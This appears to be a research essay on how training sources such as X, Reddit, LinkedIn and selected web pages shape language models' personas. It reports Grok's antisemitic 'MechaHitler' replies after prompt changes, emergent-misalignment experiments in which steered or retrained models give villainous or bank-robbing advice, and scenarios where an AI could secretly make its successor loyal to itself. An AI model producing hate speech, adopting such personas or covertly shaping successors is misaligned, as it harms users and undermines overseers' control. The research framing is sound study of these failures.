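The researchers built each sequence in five steps, replacing each symbol with two or three others. Each step used one of two sets of replacement rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the choice of rules at one, three or all five steps. Half of the training sequences had such labels, and the rest had blanks. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model could complete it grammatically.

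| Steps revealed by the labels | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given | 50 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given a five-symbol prompt, the model trained without labels completed 81% of the sequences correctly, and the model trained with full labels completed none correctly. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up, and those with partial labels did slightly better than the one without. Higuchi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which labels make it easier to learn what each source is like but harder to learn which source a text comes from. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations after five symbols identified the grammar only about as well as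 chance in the models trained with three or five labels.

However, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well, even early in a sequence. At the sixth symbol, the loss was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with full labels. This is puzzling because a model that had no information about which grammar was in use should have made worse predictions. Perhaps many small errors add up over a whole sequence without noticeably affecting the average loss, but this explanation seems incomplete.

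If real venues work the same way, labelled training would make a model's venue personas depend more on obvious cues. The model might write a convincing LinkedIn post when given LinkedIn's address, yet fail to recognise LinkedIn from the phrase "thrilled to announce". This would also help explain why Fan and colleagues found an advantage only with worked examples, which give the model more text to infer the source from. But real text contains many more clues to its source than these sequences do, so the effect may be much weaker.

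### Grok on X in July 2025

On X, other people's posts often serve as the venue cue. Users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly in the thread. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI apologised a few days later. According to its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was an update that had been active for 16 hours. It brought back old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

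xAI said it had experimented with Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three that it identified. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

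According to xAI, the instruction to match the tone and context of posts already in the thread led Grok to go along with them, even if they contained hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The other instructions encouraged it to put an engaging reply ahead of its usual values. xAI didn't say which threads were involved or publish the results of its experiments, so we can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

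The instructions essentially told Grok to act like a newcomer to an online community, reading the earlier posts and writing something that fits in. But a person who joins a hateful thread can also decide that it isn't worth fitting in with. Grok's normal instructions and training apparently kept it from matching such threads most of the time, and the three lines weakened that restraint.

### Was it the context or the training?

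If xAI's account is right, the incident was a rough natural experiment in which the underlying model stayed the same and the extremist replies appeared when the instructions changed. That change in context would explain why Grok behaved this way on July 8 and not a week earlier.

Training may also have contributed. Grok had to have learned how extremists write before it could imitate them, and another model might not have gone along with the same thread under the same instructions. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought it likely that training and the material Grok gathered had both contributed. This is plausible because Grok learned partly from posts on X, but it is a judgement rather than a measured result.

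There is also some doubt about which instructions caused the replies. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder reported that the instructions also told Grok not to blindly follow mainstream opinion or the media. The "politically incorrect" line isn't among the three that xAI later blamed, although one of them is similar. It may have contributed to the replies without being enough to cause them by itself.

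To separate the effects of context from those of training, researchers could give the same instructions and threads to several assistants. If they all became extremist, the context would be enough to cause the change, at least for assistants of that kind. If only Grok did, the next step would be to train one copy of a model with posts from X and another without them, then give both the same test. xAI could do this much more easily than outsiders, who don't have access to Grok's training data or to copies of the model from different stages of training.

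### Seven months of Grok's replies

Grok's replies in ordinary threads give some idea of how it behaves without such an unusual push. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 and ran Detoxify over Grok's replies. Detoxify flagged 366 replies as toxic, or about 0.09% of them.

Three people read the flagged replies and found two common patterns. In one, a user asked for a persona. Someone asked Grok to translate a post about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing, and it did. In the other, Grok copied a user's tone. After someone swore at it, it correctly explained why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water, but swore plenty itself. Here, at least, the cue affected style more than content.

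One of the insulting replies refers to March 17 as "today", so Grok could write such replies well before the July update. We don't know what that user had asked for or what instructions Grok had then. The code xAI blamed was old, so similar instructions may have been in force earlier in the year.

The low rate suggests that an abusive persona was not Grok's default, even though it had learned from posts on X and was replying there. But Migliarini and colleagues point out that deleted posts are missing, which makes 0.09% a lower bound. The program detected no attacks on people's identity, although the period included the "MechaHitler" replies. Some of the worst replies had probably been deleted before the researchers could collect them, and the researchers collected fewer threads in July than in most other months. A program that looks for abusive language may also miss politely worded praise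 for Hitler. The figure also doesn't show whether Grok had picked up milder habits from X, such as sounding too sure of itself.

### Reddit self-descriptions as cues

Caron and Srivastava (2022) showed the effect of context on a small scale in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*. They tested two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, without further training. The models completed 50 statements from a Big Five questionnaire, such as "I am ___ the life of the party", by choosing among five words from "never" to "always".

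The researchers collected 1,119 comments from Reddit threads in which people described their own personalities, and put each one before the questionnaire. Comments containing words like "friendly" tended to raise extraversion scores, while those containing "don't like people" tended to lower them. For agreeableness, "love" raised the score and swear words lowered it. Many other phrases affected the scores for no obvious reason. Depending on the context, BERT's conscientiousness score could fall almost anywhere between the lowest and highest human scores.

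They then asked 404 people to take the questionnaire and describe themselves. When GPT-2 read a person's description before answering, its scores correlated with that person's at up to 0.48. This figure seems to combine all five traits, which probably makes it too high. On average, people score higher on openness than on emotional stability, and so does GPT-2 without any description, so their scores would correlate somewhat even if GPT-2 ignored the descriptions.

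These comments are cues about a person more than about a site. Someone who writes that they dislike people has almost answered the questionnaire already, and the researchers didn't compare Reddit with another site. The experiment does show that a few sentences can change a model's test scores a lot without any change to the model. In any personality test of a model trained on a platform, a stray cue in the prompt could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the training.

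### Why the default persona could still change

A model can learn to adopt a persona on cue while its default persona also changes. Most of these experiments could not have detected a change in the default, because they compared a model with itself, with and without a cue. Suppose one model scores 10 for hostility with no cue and 40 with a 4chan address, and a copy with extra training on forum posts scores 20 and 50. The address adds 30 points in both cases, so a study that measured only the cue's effect would miss that the copy scores twice as high by default.

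Detecting the effect of adding or removing a venue requires two models, one trained with that venue's pages and one without, and a prompt that contains no cue. Li and colleagues trained such models by adding 4chan posts to pretraining, but many of their prompts acted as cues. Gao and colleagues compared models trained on the same kinds of pages with and without labels, so their results can't show that effect.

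Labels may affect how much a venue's persona spreads to other contexts. Training a model to write insecure code usually makes it broadly harmful. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that were instructed to be malicious and evil during this training. When later used without such an instruction, they very rarely behaved harmfully, apparently because they had learned to associate most of the harmful behavior with the instruction.

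The models had still learned the behaviour. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite, could trigger it. If venue labels work the same way, a model trained on labelled posts from /pol/ might be polite in most conversations but turn hostile when someone mentions 4chan, perhaps even when they ask it not to sound like 4chan.

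We could test this by training three copies of a model: one on ordinary web pages, one on the same pages plus forum posts, and one on both with an address before each post. We would then ask each copy everyday questions with no address. If the second copy were ruder than the first and the third were not, the addresses would have kept the forum's persona out of the model's default one. But MeCo's last phase trains on text without addresses, to restore abilities that the model had tied to them. If that text included forum posts, it might bring their tone into the default persona as well.

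## LinkedIn positivity and the tone of AI assistants

People often say that AI assistants sound like LinkedIn, but they mean different things by it. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender warns that chasing "ChatGPT level polish" encourages the "LinkedIn average", her name for the bland corporate speech common on the site. TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up* complains of nearly the opposite, that ChatGPT is effusive whether a user pitches a world-changing innovation or asks about spending three hours on TikTok. Bender's description fits the composed professional in the developers' LinkedIn posts, while TechRadar's is closer to Dana's "Thrilled to announce".

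No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on LinkedIn posts and then tests its persona, so we don't know whether LinkedIn causes either tone. LinkedIn has trained models on its own data, but for other purposes. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a model that finds posts a member is likely to react to, comment on or linger over. *LinkedIn Post Embeddings* (2024) describes one that turns posts into lists of numbers for search and recommendation. Neither model is meant to write text, so neither provides evidence about tone.

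The companies behind the main assistants don't publish how much LinkedIn text they train on. Much of the site requires a login, so an ordinary web crawl probably misses a lot of it. But public posts aren't hard to get, and Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) obtained 1.4 million from a commercial data provider for *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*. LinkedIn has said since 2024 that it may use members' posts to train AI that generates content, unless they opt out, but this isn't evidence of what other companies' models have learned from.

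Company websites, press releases, job adverts and coaching blogs also use language similar to LinkedIn's, and they are common on the open web. A model could therefore learn to sound like LinkedIn without training on any LinkedIn posts.

### How upbeat are assistants?

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, compared assistants with people answering the same questions. They collected open-ended posts from 175 subreddits, along with users' comments of 100 to 300 words, and asked six models to comment on a subset of the posts. A classifier trained on Reddit discussions then estimated the probability that each comment showed a high level of each Big Five trait. The table gives the average scores, with the models at their least random setting.

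| Writer | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.309 | 0.512 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.330 | 0.518 | 0.490 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.354 | 0.493 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.376 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.493 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.416 | 0.450 | 0.491 |

All six models came across as more agreeable than the Reddit users. Measured in standard deviations of the human comments, the gap was 1.6 for Llama but only 0.3 for Claude. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also say that every model was less neurotic than people, but Claude scored slightly higher. Extraversion, where we would expect gushing enthusiasm to show up, was almost the same for the models and the Reddit users.

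This pattern doesn't point clearly to LinkedIn. The developers who posted on both LinkedIn and X seemed equally agreeable on the two sites, so high agreeableness isn't distinctive of LinkedIn. However, five of the six models had low neuroticism, which is distinctive of LinkedIn.

The experiment also doesn't measure the models' default persona, because they were prompted to "behave like several social media users". That instruction is a venue cue, and a model's imitation of a Redditor can be a caricature, as when Gemini overdid the sarcasm. The models still seem to have kept some of their usual manner, since quite a few comments opened with phrases such as "I'm so glad you shared this".

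Assistants also lean positive in other comparisons. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), chats written by models were more positive than two collections of human chats, except that OpenAI's o3 matched the human tone in one of the collections. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared answers from real people with answers from model-generated personas. The personas used words like "harmony" and "support" more often, and words like "violence" and "corruption" less often.

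But AI-assisted writing differs grammatically from a LinkedIn announcement. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a language model contained half as many pronouns as essays written without one, and a third more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, a model cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. Dana's post is mostly about "I" and "me", so an assistant that removes the first person makes writing less like Dana's and more like Bender's bland corporate speech.

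### Answering to look good

Personality questionnaires make assistants look even nicer. Job applicants tend to tick the box that says they are hardworking, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*, and models do something similar. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers skewed towards favourable traits, with inflated extraversion and lowered neuroticism. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), the skew appears once a model can infer that someone is evaluating it.

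*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine assistants by giving them invented characters to play. Because the researchers had chosen each character's traits, they could measure how far the answers strayed in a flattering direction. On ordinary rating scales, all the models showed a large bias. The researchers then had the models choose between pairs of statements that were about equally flattering and rate how strongly they preferred one. This greatly reduced the bias while mostly preserving the characters' intended traits.

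Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, examined whether the flattering answers carry over to ordinary conversation. They used 104 real questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. Ratings by 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular traits and values. The researchers calculated how likely a model was to write each reply, rather than asking it to describe itself.

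Across eight assistants, two Big Five questionnaires ranked each model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77. The longer questionnaire's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking based on replies. One reason may be that it is easy to tell what the questionnaires measure. "Has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness. When Song and colleagues replaced it with "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly", and disguised the other statements in the same way, the models' answers on each trait became much less consistent.

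### Base models and their assistants

If professional and promotional web text makes assistants upbeat, their base models should already lean that way. If the cause is post-training that rewards pleasing answers, the tone should appear or grow only after that training. Song and colleagues compared four base models from the Qwen and Gemma families with their assistant versions on agreeableness and two values, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone).

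On the questionnaires, post-training raised these scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on scales of five or six points. On the replies to real questions, it raised them in seven comparisons and lowered them in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training therefore taught these models to describe themselves as kinder without consistently making them favour kinder replies. But the researchers scored ready-made replies, so they would not have detected an assistant that adds an opener like "What a fantastic question!" to the same advice.

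Some of the positivity may come from pretraining. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money, on a scale from −50 to 50. People given this task rate gains and losses about equally strongly, but eight of nine assistants rated gains more strongly overall. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did too, rating winning £5 at about 41 on average and losing £5 at about −32.

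This result comes from only one base model, and Marks and Vollberg call it preliminary. The bias is also fragile, since it vanished in one assistant and reversed in another when each rated all the amounts in a single prompt. And a model that rates a win too highly doesn't necessarily sound cheerful.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the choice of pretraining text affects tone. Models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, tended to complete prompts about ethnic groups with text that was more positive than Wikipedia's text about those groups. Models trained on the researchers' own dataset were more neutral. Results for prompts about men and women were mixed, and the paper does not identify which web pages were responsible.

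Agreeing with the user also seems to begin in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. These heads already did this in the base model, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116. The parts of the model that look up the correct answer barely changed.

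*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a LinkedIn persona inside a base model. The study recorded the internal activations of three assistants as they played 275 roles. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to reviewers, analysts and consultants, and the models' default persona was near the consultants' end. Steering base models towards the assistant end of a closely related direction mainly brought out helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

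Many consultants and coaches are on LinkedIn, but they also write books, reports and company websites. The character also isn't much of a self-promoter. The traits most similar to Llama's default persona included "strategic", "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive", and "narcissist" was among the roles least like the default persona in two of the three models. These results again fit the composed professional better than the gushing one, and agree with the persona selection model.

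Post-training can still change that character's tone a great deal. According to TechRadar, ChatGPT became noticeably more intense after an update in April. Developers rarely repeat pretraining for an update like this, so later training is the likelier cause. The blogger Sean Goedecke thought that GPT-4o used the punched-up style heavily and that GPT-4.5 and Claude didn't use it at all. His possible explanations include human raters' preference for such answers and an awkward effect of the training data. If web text alone set the tone, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both made by OpenAI, probably wouldn't differ so much.

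Research on style mostly finds that base models write more like people than post-trained models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing in English. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which base Llama models also imitated people better than the post-trained ones did. The post-trained models used present participial clauses, such as "highlighting the need for change", two to five times as often as people.

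*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) disputes this because it found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence in four pairs of base and post-trained models. But the divergence rose in three of the four, once by a factor of thirteen, so the measurements were probably too noisy to rule out an effect.

Different companies' post-training can push the same habit in opposite directions. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four in about 8,200 words and Meta's assistant version produced none, while an OpenAI model used about 14 per thousand words. The study used a small sample and had no OpenAI base model for comparison.

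The most plausible explanation is therefore that pretraining supplies a helpful, professional character, and post-training selects it and exaggerates some of its habits to a degree that varies by company. None of these experiments separates LinkedIn's influence from that of other professional writing on the web.

### When assistants write LinkedIn posts

If assistants are more cheerful than LinkedIn's users, posts written with AI should be more positive than other posts. Wu and colleagues provide a way to check this. They scored 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026, using EditLens, a program that estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how heavily AI has generated or edited a text.

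People who use AI a lot may differ from people who don't, so the main analysis compared posts by the same author. It covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. The table shows how a post tended to differ from the author's other posts for each 0.1 rise in its AI score.

| Feature of the post | Change per 0.1 rise in AI score |
|---|---|
| Reactions and comments combined | +1.5% |
| Length | +3.0% |
| Asks readers to follow | +5.0% |
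| Asks readers to comment | +3.1% |
| Asks readers to share | +1.6% |
| Ends with a question | −6.1% |
| Contains a link | −11.9% |
| Positive sentiment | −0.4% of a standard deviation |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Only 2.4% of posts asked readers to follow the author, so a 5% increase brings the figure to about 2.5%. Moving from the bottom of the AI scale to the top would lower sentiment by only about 4% of a standard deviation, which no reader would notice.

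These results complicate the stereotype, because AI doesn't seem to be making LinkedIn more cheerful. If anything, it makes posts longer and a little more focused on gaining followers. One possible reason is that people on LinkedIn already write about as positively as an assistant would. If so, the remark that assistants sound like LinkedIn is partly true. Another possible reason is that assistants largely keep the tone of the draft or instructions they receive.

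*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a small experiment that fits both explanations. The researchers had four models rewrite 99 LinkedIn posts from before 2020, with three kinds of prompt. The rewrites had more words, punctuation and paragraphs, but their sentiment changed comparatively little. Google's small Gemma model changed sentiment the most, by 17%. Because the rewrites are versions of the same posts, differences between authors or occasions can't explain the changes.

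AI-assisted posts attracted more engagement in Wu and colleagues' data, but an upbeat persona doesn't explain this either. Happier posts got more reactions and comments, yet the AI-assisted posts were very slightly less happy. In a statistical breakdown, greater length accounted for about 60% of the association between AI use and engagement, fewer links for 34%, and requests for engagement, including closing questions, for about 5%.

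The study is correlational, so it can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. Comparing posts by the same person removes differences between people, but not differences between occasions. Suppose Dana uses ChatGPT to polish the announcement of her new job, but writes a quick note about a conference without it. The announcement would probably have got more reactions anyway.

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting history received 5.6% more engagement per post, and those whose scores fell by at least that much received 6.4% less. But someone who decides to take LinkedIn more seriously might start using AI and put more effort into their posts at the same time. To separate the effects of AI and effort, researchers could ask people to write drafts and then randomly choose which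 ones an assistant edits before posting.

The detector also mistakes some human writing for AI-generated text. Wu and colleagues ran it on 109,355 posts from 2012 to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The average score was 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent posts. It classified 6.6% of the old posts as AI-generated, compared with 23.2% of the recent ones. If the detector still misjudges human writing at the same rate, at least 18% of the recent posts must have involved AI.

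The old posts were written before AI assistants existed, so their scores can only reflect how people wrote. Some of the variation in recent scores must also come from how people write, so a post could score higher than its author's others just because it is more polished. Repeating the within-author analysis on the old posts would be a useful check. If an author's posts with higher "AI scores" got more engagement even then, the recent pattern would be partly due to a style that predates assistants.

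### Could AI-written posts shape the next models?

LinkedIn posts written by AI assistants could now reinforce the assistants' tone, whatever first produced it. An assistant writes posts, a developer collects them as training text, and the next model learns from them and writes more. People may add to the loop by imitating AI. An interviewee in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is changing the way we communicate* says that people unconsciously copy AI's tone because they want to match what looks professional.

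The strength of such a loop depends on the share of posts that AI writes and on how much a change in the posts alters the next model. In an invented example, AI writes 40% of posts, and each one-point rise in the average cheerfulness of all posts makes the next model 0.2 points more cheerful. If an assistant becomes one point more cheerful, the average post rises by 0.4 points and the next model by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points. The effect then fades quickly, with the following round adding only 0.0064 points and all the rounds together adding less than 0.09.

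A runaway loop would need a product of at least 1, so even if AI wrote every post, each model would have to copy the full change or exaggerate it. Nobody has measured the second quantity, a platform's effect on a model's default persona, for LinkedIn. It would presumably be small if LinkedIn posts were a small part of the pretraining mixture.

The evidence doesn't suggest that AI text has made base models much less human. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 imitated human writing very well, and the researchers suggest this is partly because it hadn't trained on earlier models' output. But the newer Llama 3.1 base model did better overall. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that Qwen base models became better at predicting human behaviour with each generation, while the gap between them and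 their assistant versions grew. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI text on the web were steadily turning base models into assistants. Neither result concerns cheerfulness, so a feedback loop affecting only tone could have gone unnoticed.

Even if a new base model sounded like an assistant, LinkedIn might not be the reason. Developers also train models on text they generate with earlier models, which would have the same effect even if no one posted that text online.

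A direct test could use the two sets of posts that Wu and colleagues collected. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on posts from before 2022, a second on recent posts with low AI scores, and a third on recent posts with high ones, keeping length and topic similar. They would then ask each copy everyday questions that don't mention LinkedIn. If the third copy sounded more like an assistant than the other two, and still did after all three had the same post-training, that would show that AI-written posts can pass on their tone. To show that this happens in practice, developers would also need to disclose how many such posts are in their training data.

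Judging by the posts Wu and colleagues studied, the loop would be more likely to teach models to write more and ask for followers than to make them more cheerful.

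## Web pages behind the hostile personas of language models

Researchers have tried to trace language models' hostility to particular web pages, which nobody has done for an assistant's cheerfulness. They start from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. For example, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Car maintenance has nothing to do with banks, so the model presumably learned this villainous manner earlier, and pretraining is the obvious place to look.

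### A toxic persona inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the source in the model's activations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which only 64 were active at any token. Each feature is a direction, like the toxicity direction that Li and colleagues steered their 4chan models away from. A *persona feature* corresponds to a kind of character.

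The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, so its features describe what the model had learned before it became an assistant. They then trained copies of the finished assistant on wrong advice, using 6,000 questions for each field, and recorded which features became more active on 44 questions that tend to bring out bad behaviour. They steered the original GPT-4o along the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and kept the ten that were most effective at producing misaligned answers.

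The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained copies. The persona selection model would predict these results.

Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. One was most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on snarky reviews. Sarcasm is much more common online than villainy, so a forum could contribute to these features even if none of its users were malicious.

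The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Training on a platform's posts might likewise change a model's features before any test detects a change in its behaviour.

### Persona features in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four assistants with public weights. They trained copies of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, each 30 times. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

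| Model | Misaligned after harmful advice | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Copies trained on good advice in the same fields gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The researchers steered the original assistants, which had received no harmful training, and allowed at most 10% of the answers to be incoherent.

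The 62% is an outlier. The two Gemma models were the only ones in which steering a single feature caused more misalignment than the harmful advice had. The 62% is also the best result from 29 features tested at several strengths, so a fresh test would give a somewhat lower figure. Of the 126 hand-picked features across the four models, 25 caused misalignment. But picking the best of many can't explain the whole effect, because randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, even at their best strength.

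The strongest features represent different hostile personas. Llama's responds to over-the-top praise and grandiose titles, while Gemma 3's responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Other effective features respond to sarcasm, deception or talk of secret missions.

### Which web pages activate the features?

The companies that made these models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by how strongly each page activated the feature on average.

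Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts about politics or morality, or descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. The top pages for the villain and domination features were mostly about a few topics. The sarcasm features picked out pages on many subjects that shared a mocking tone, and for some features no topic supplied more than 10% of the top pages. A persona feature can therefore reflect a manner of writing that appears across the web. The researchers sorted pages by topic rather than by site, so their results don't show whether any platform contributed more than its share.

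High activation on a page doesn't prove that the model learned the feature from that page. A model could learn about villains from novels and recognise one on a fan site. As a partial check, the researchers trained each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages did at least push the model in the expected direction.

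### Training on the pages themselves

A feature can become more active without changing how the assistant behaves. To test whether behavior changes too, Vetter and colleagues turned pages into training examples in two ways. In the first, a model wrote a question to fit each human-written page, and the page served as the assistant's answer after GPT-4o-mini removed the web clutter while keeping the content and tone. In the second, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. They also applied both methods to randomly chosen pages.

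The table gives results for 1,000 examples at the higher of the two training intensities used for all four kinds of data.

| Training examples | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, selected pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written, random pages | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Model-written, from selected pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
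| Model-written, from random pages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training on the model-written answers made Gemma 3 misaligned about 10% of the time while leaving it mostly coherent. Training on the human-written pages produced less misalignment and far more nonsense. Model-written answers based on random pages had a weaker effect, so content mattered as well as form. The effect also appeared in Gemma 2, which was misaligned 10.8% of the time after less intensive training on examples made from the pages that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak persona.

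These rates make human-written pages look a little more harmless than they are. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly writes nonsense gets a low misalignment rate. If we count only coherent answers, the selected human-written pages made Gemma 2 misaligned 8.6% of the time, against 7.5% for the model-written answers. But the random human-written pages also reach 11.1% on this measure, so the villains on the selected pages can't explain the higher rate. In Gemma 3, the model-written answers still caused more misalignment, at 11.5% against 6.7%. At the gentler training intensity, the two kinds of data caused about equally little misalignment in Gemma 3 (2.1% and 2.5%). The safest interpretation is that the human-written pages damaged the models' ability to answer questions before the pages could give the models a consistent hostile persona.

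OpenAI's Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained GPT-4o on human-written code, mathematics answers and general questions and answers, some of it faulty. As long as the model stayed coherent, it was misaligned less than 1% of the time, and the toxic persona feature barely activated. When it became less coherent, it gave odd answers. One copy trained on harmless Python code advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and, if that failed, to "pee on your lawn every morning". That sounds a lot like a Reddit comment, although the training data contained nothing like one.

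The data was mostly dull rather than hostile, so it tests the idea less directly than pages about villains do. The starting model also matters. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was already misaligned 7% of the time, and training on some harmless human-written data raised this to up to three times that level while the model stayed coherent.

### Why an answer may change an assistant more than a page does

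The two kinds of examples differed in what the answer implied about whoever gave it. Both had a question and an answer, so that format can't be all that matters.

Suppose a fan site says, "Lord Varn believes that mercy is for the weak." An assistant that repeats this sentence to a user who asked about Lord Varn is only describing the character. GPT-4o-mini might use the same page to write a question about managing staff, with the answer "Never show them mercy," which presents contempt for mercy as the assistant's own view. By the reasoning of the persona selection model, only the second example is evidence about the assistant's own character.

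Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that training ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. GPT-4o-mini's prose probably resembles what the assistants would have written anyway, so training on it may disrupt them less. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that having GPT-4o lightly rewrite human answers reduced both incoherence and misalignment. GPT-4o-mini may also have made its answers more harmful than the pages that inspired them. Having people write hostile answers from the same pages, in the style of an assistant, could settle part of this.

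If a persona's tie to the assistant's role determines how easily it transfers, personas from some sites should transfer more easily than those from others. In a LinkedIn announcement, a person talks about their own job, which gives a model little evidence of how an assistant should behave. A Stack Exchange reply answers someone's question, so it already resembles an assistant's turn. A curt reply might influence an assistant more than a boastful announcement, even if the announcement has the stronger persona.

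### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice and colleagues found that ordinary documents about AI can change an assistant's behaviour, even when they aren't written as the assistant's answers. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus a large set of model-written documents, about 1% of the total. In one model's set, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

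The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The added documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, while another 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents. The researchers tested the base models and then gave all four the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

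| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, unmatched scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Extra, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Extra, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

(The post-trained models read "You are an AI assistant" before each scenario.)

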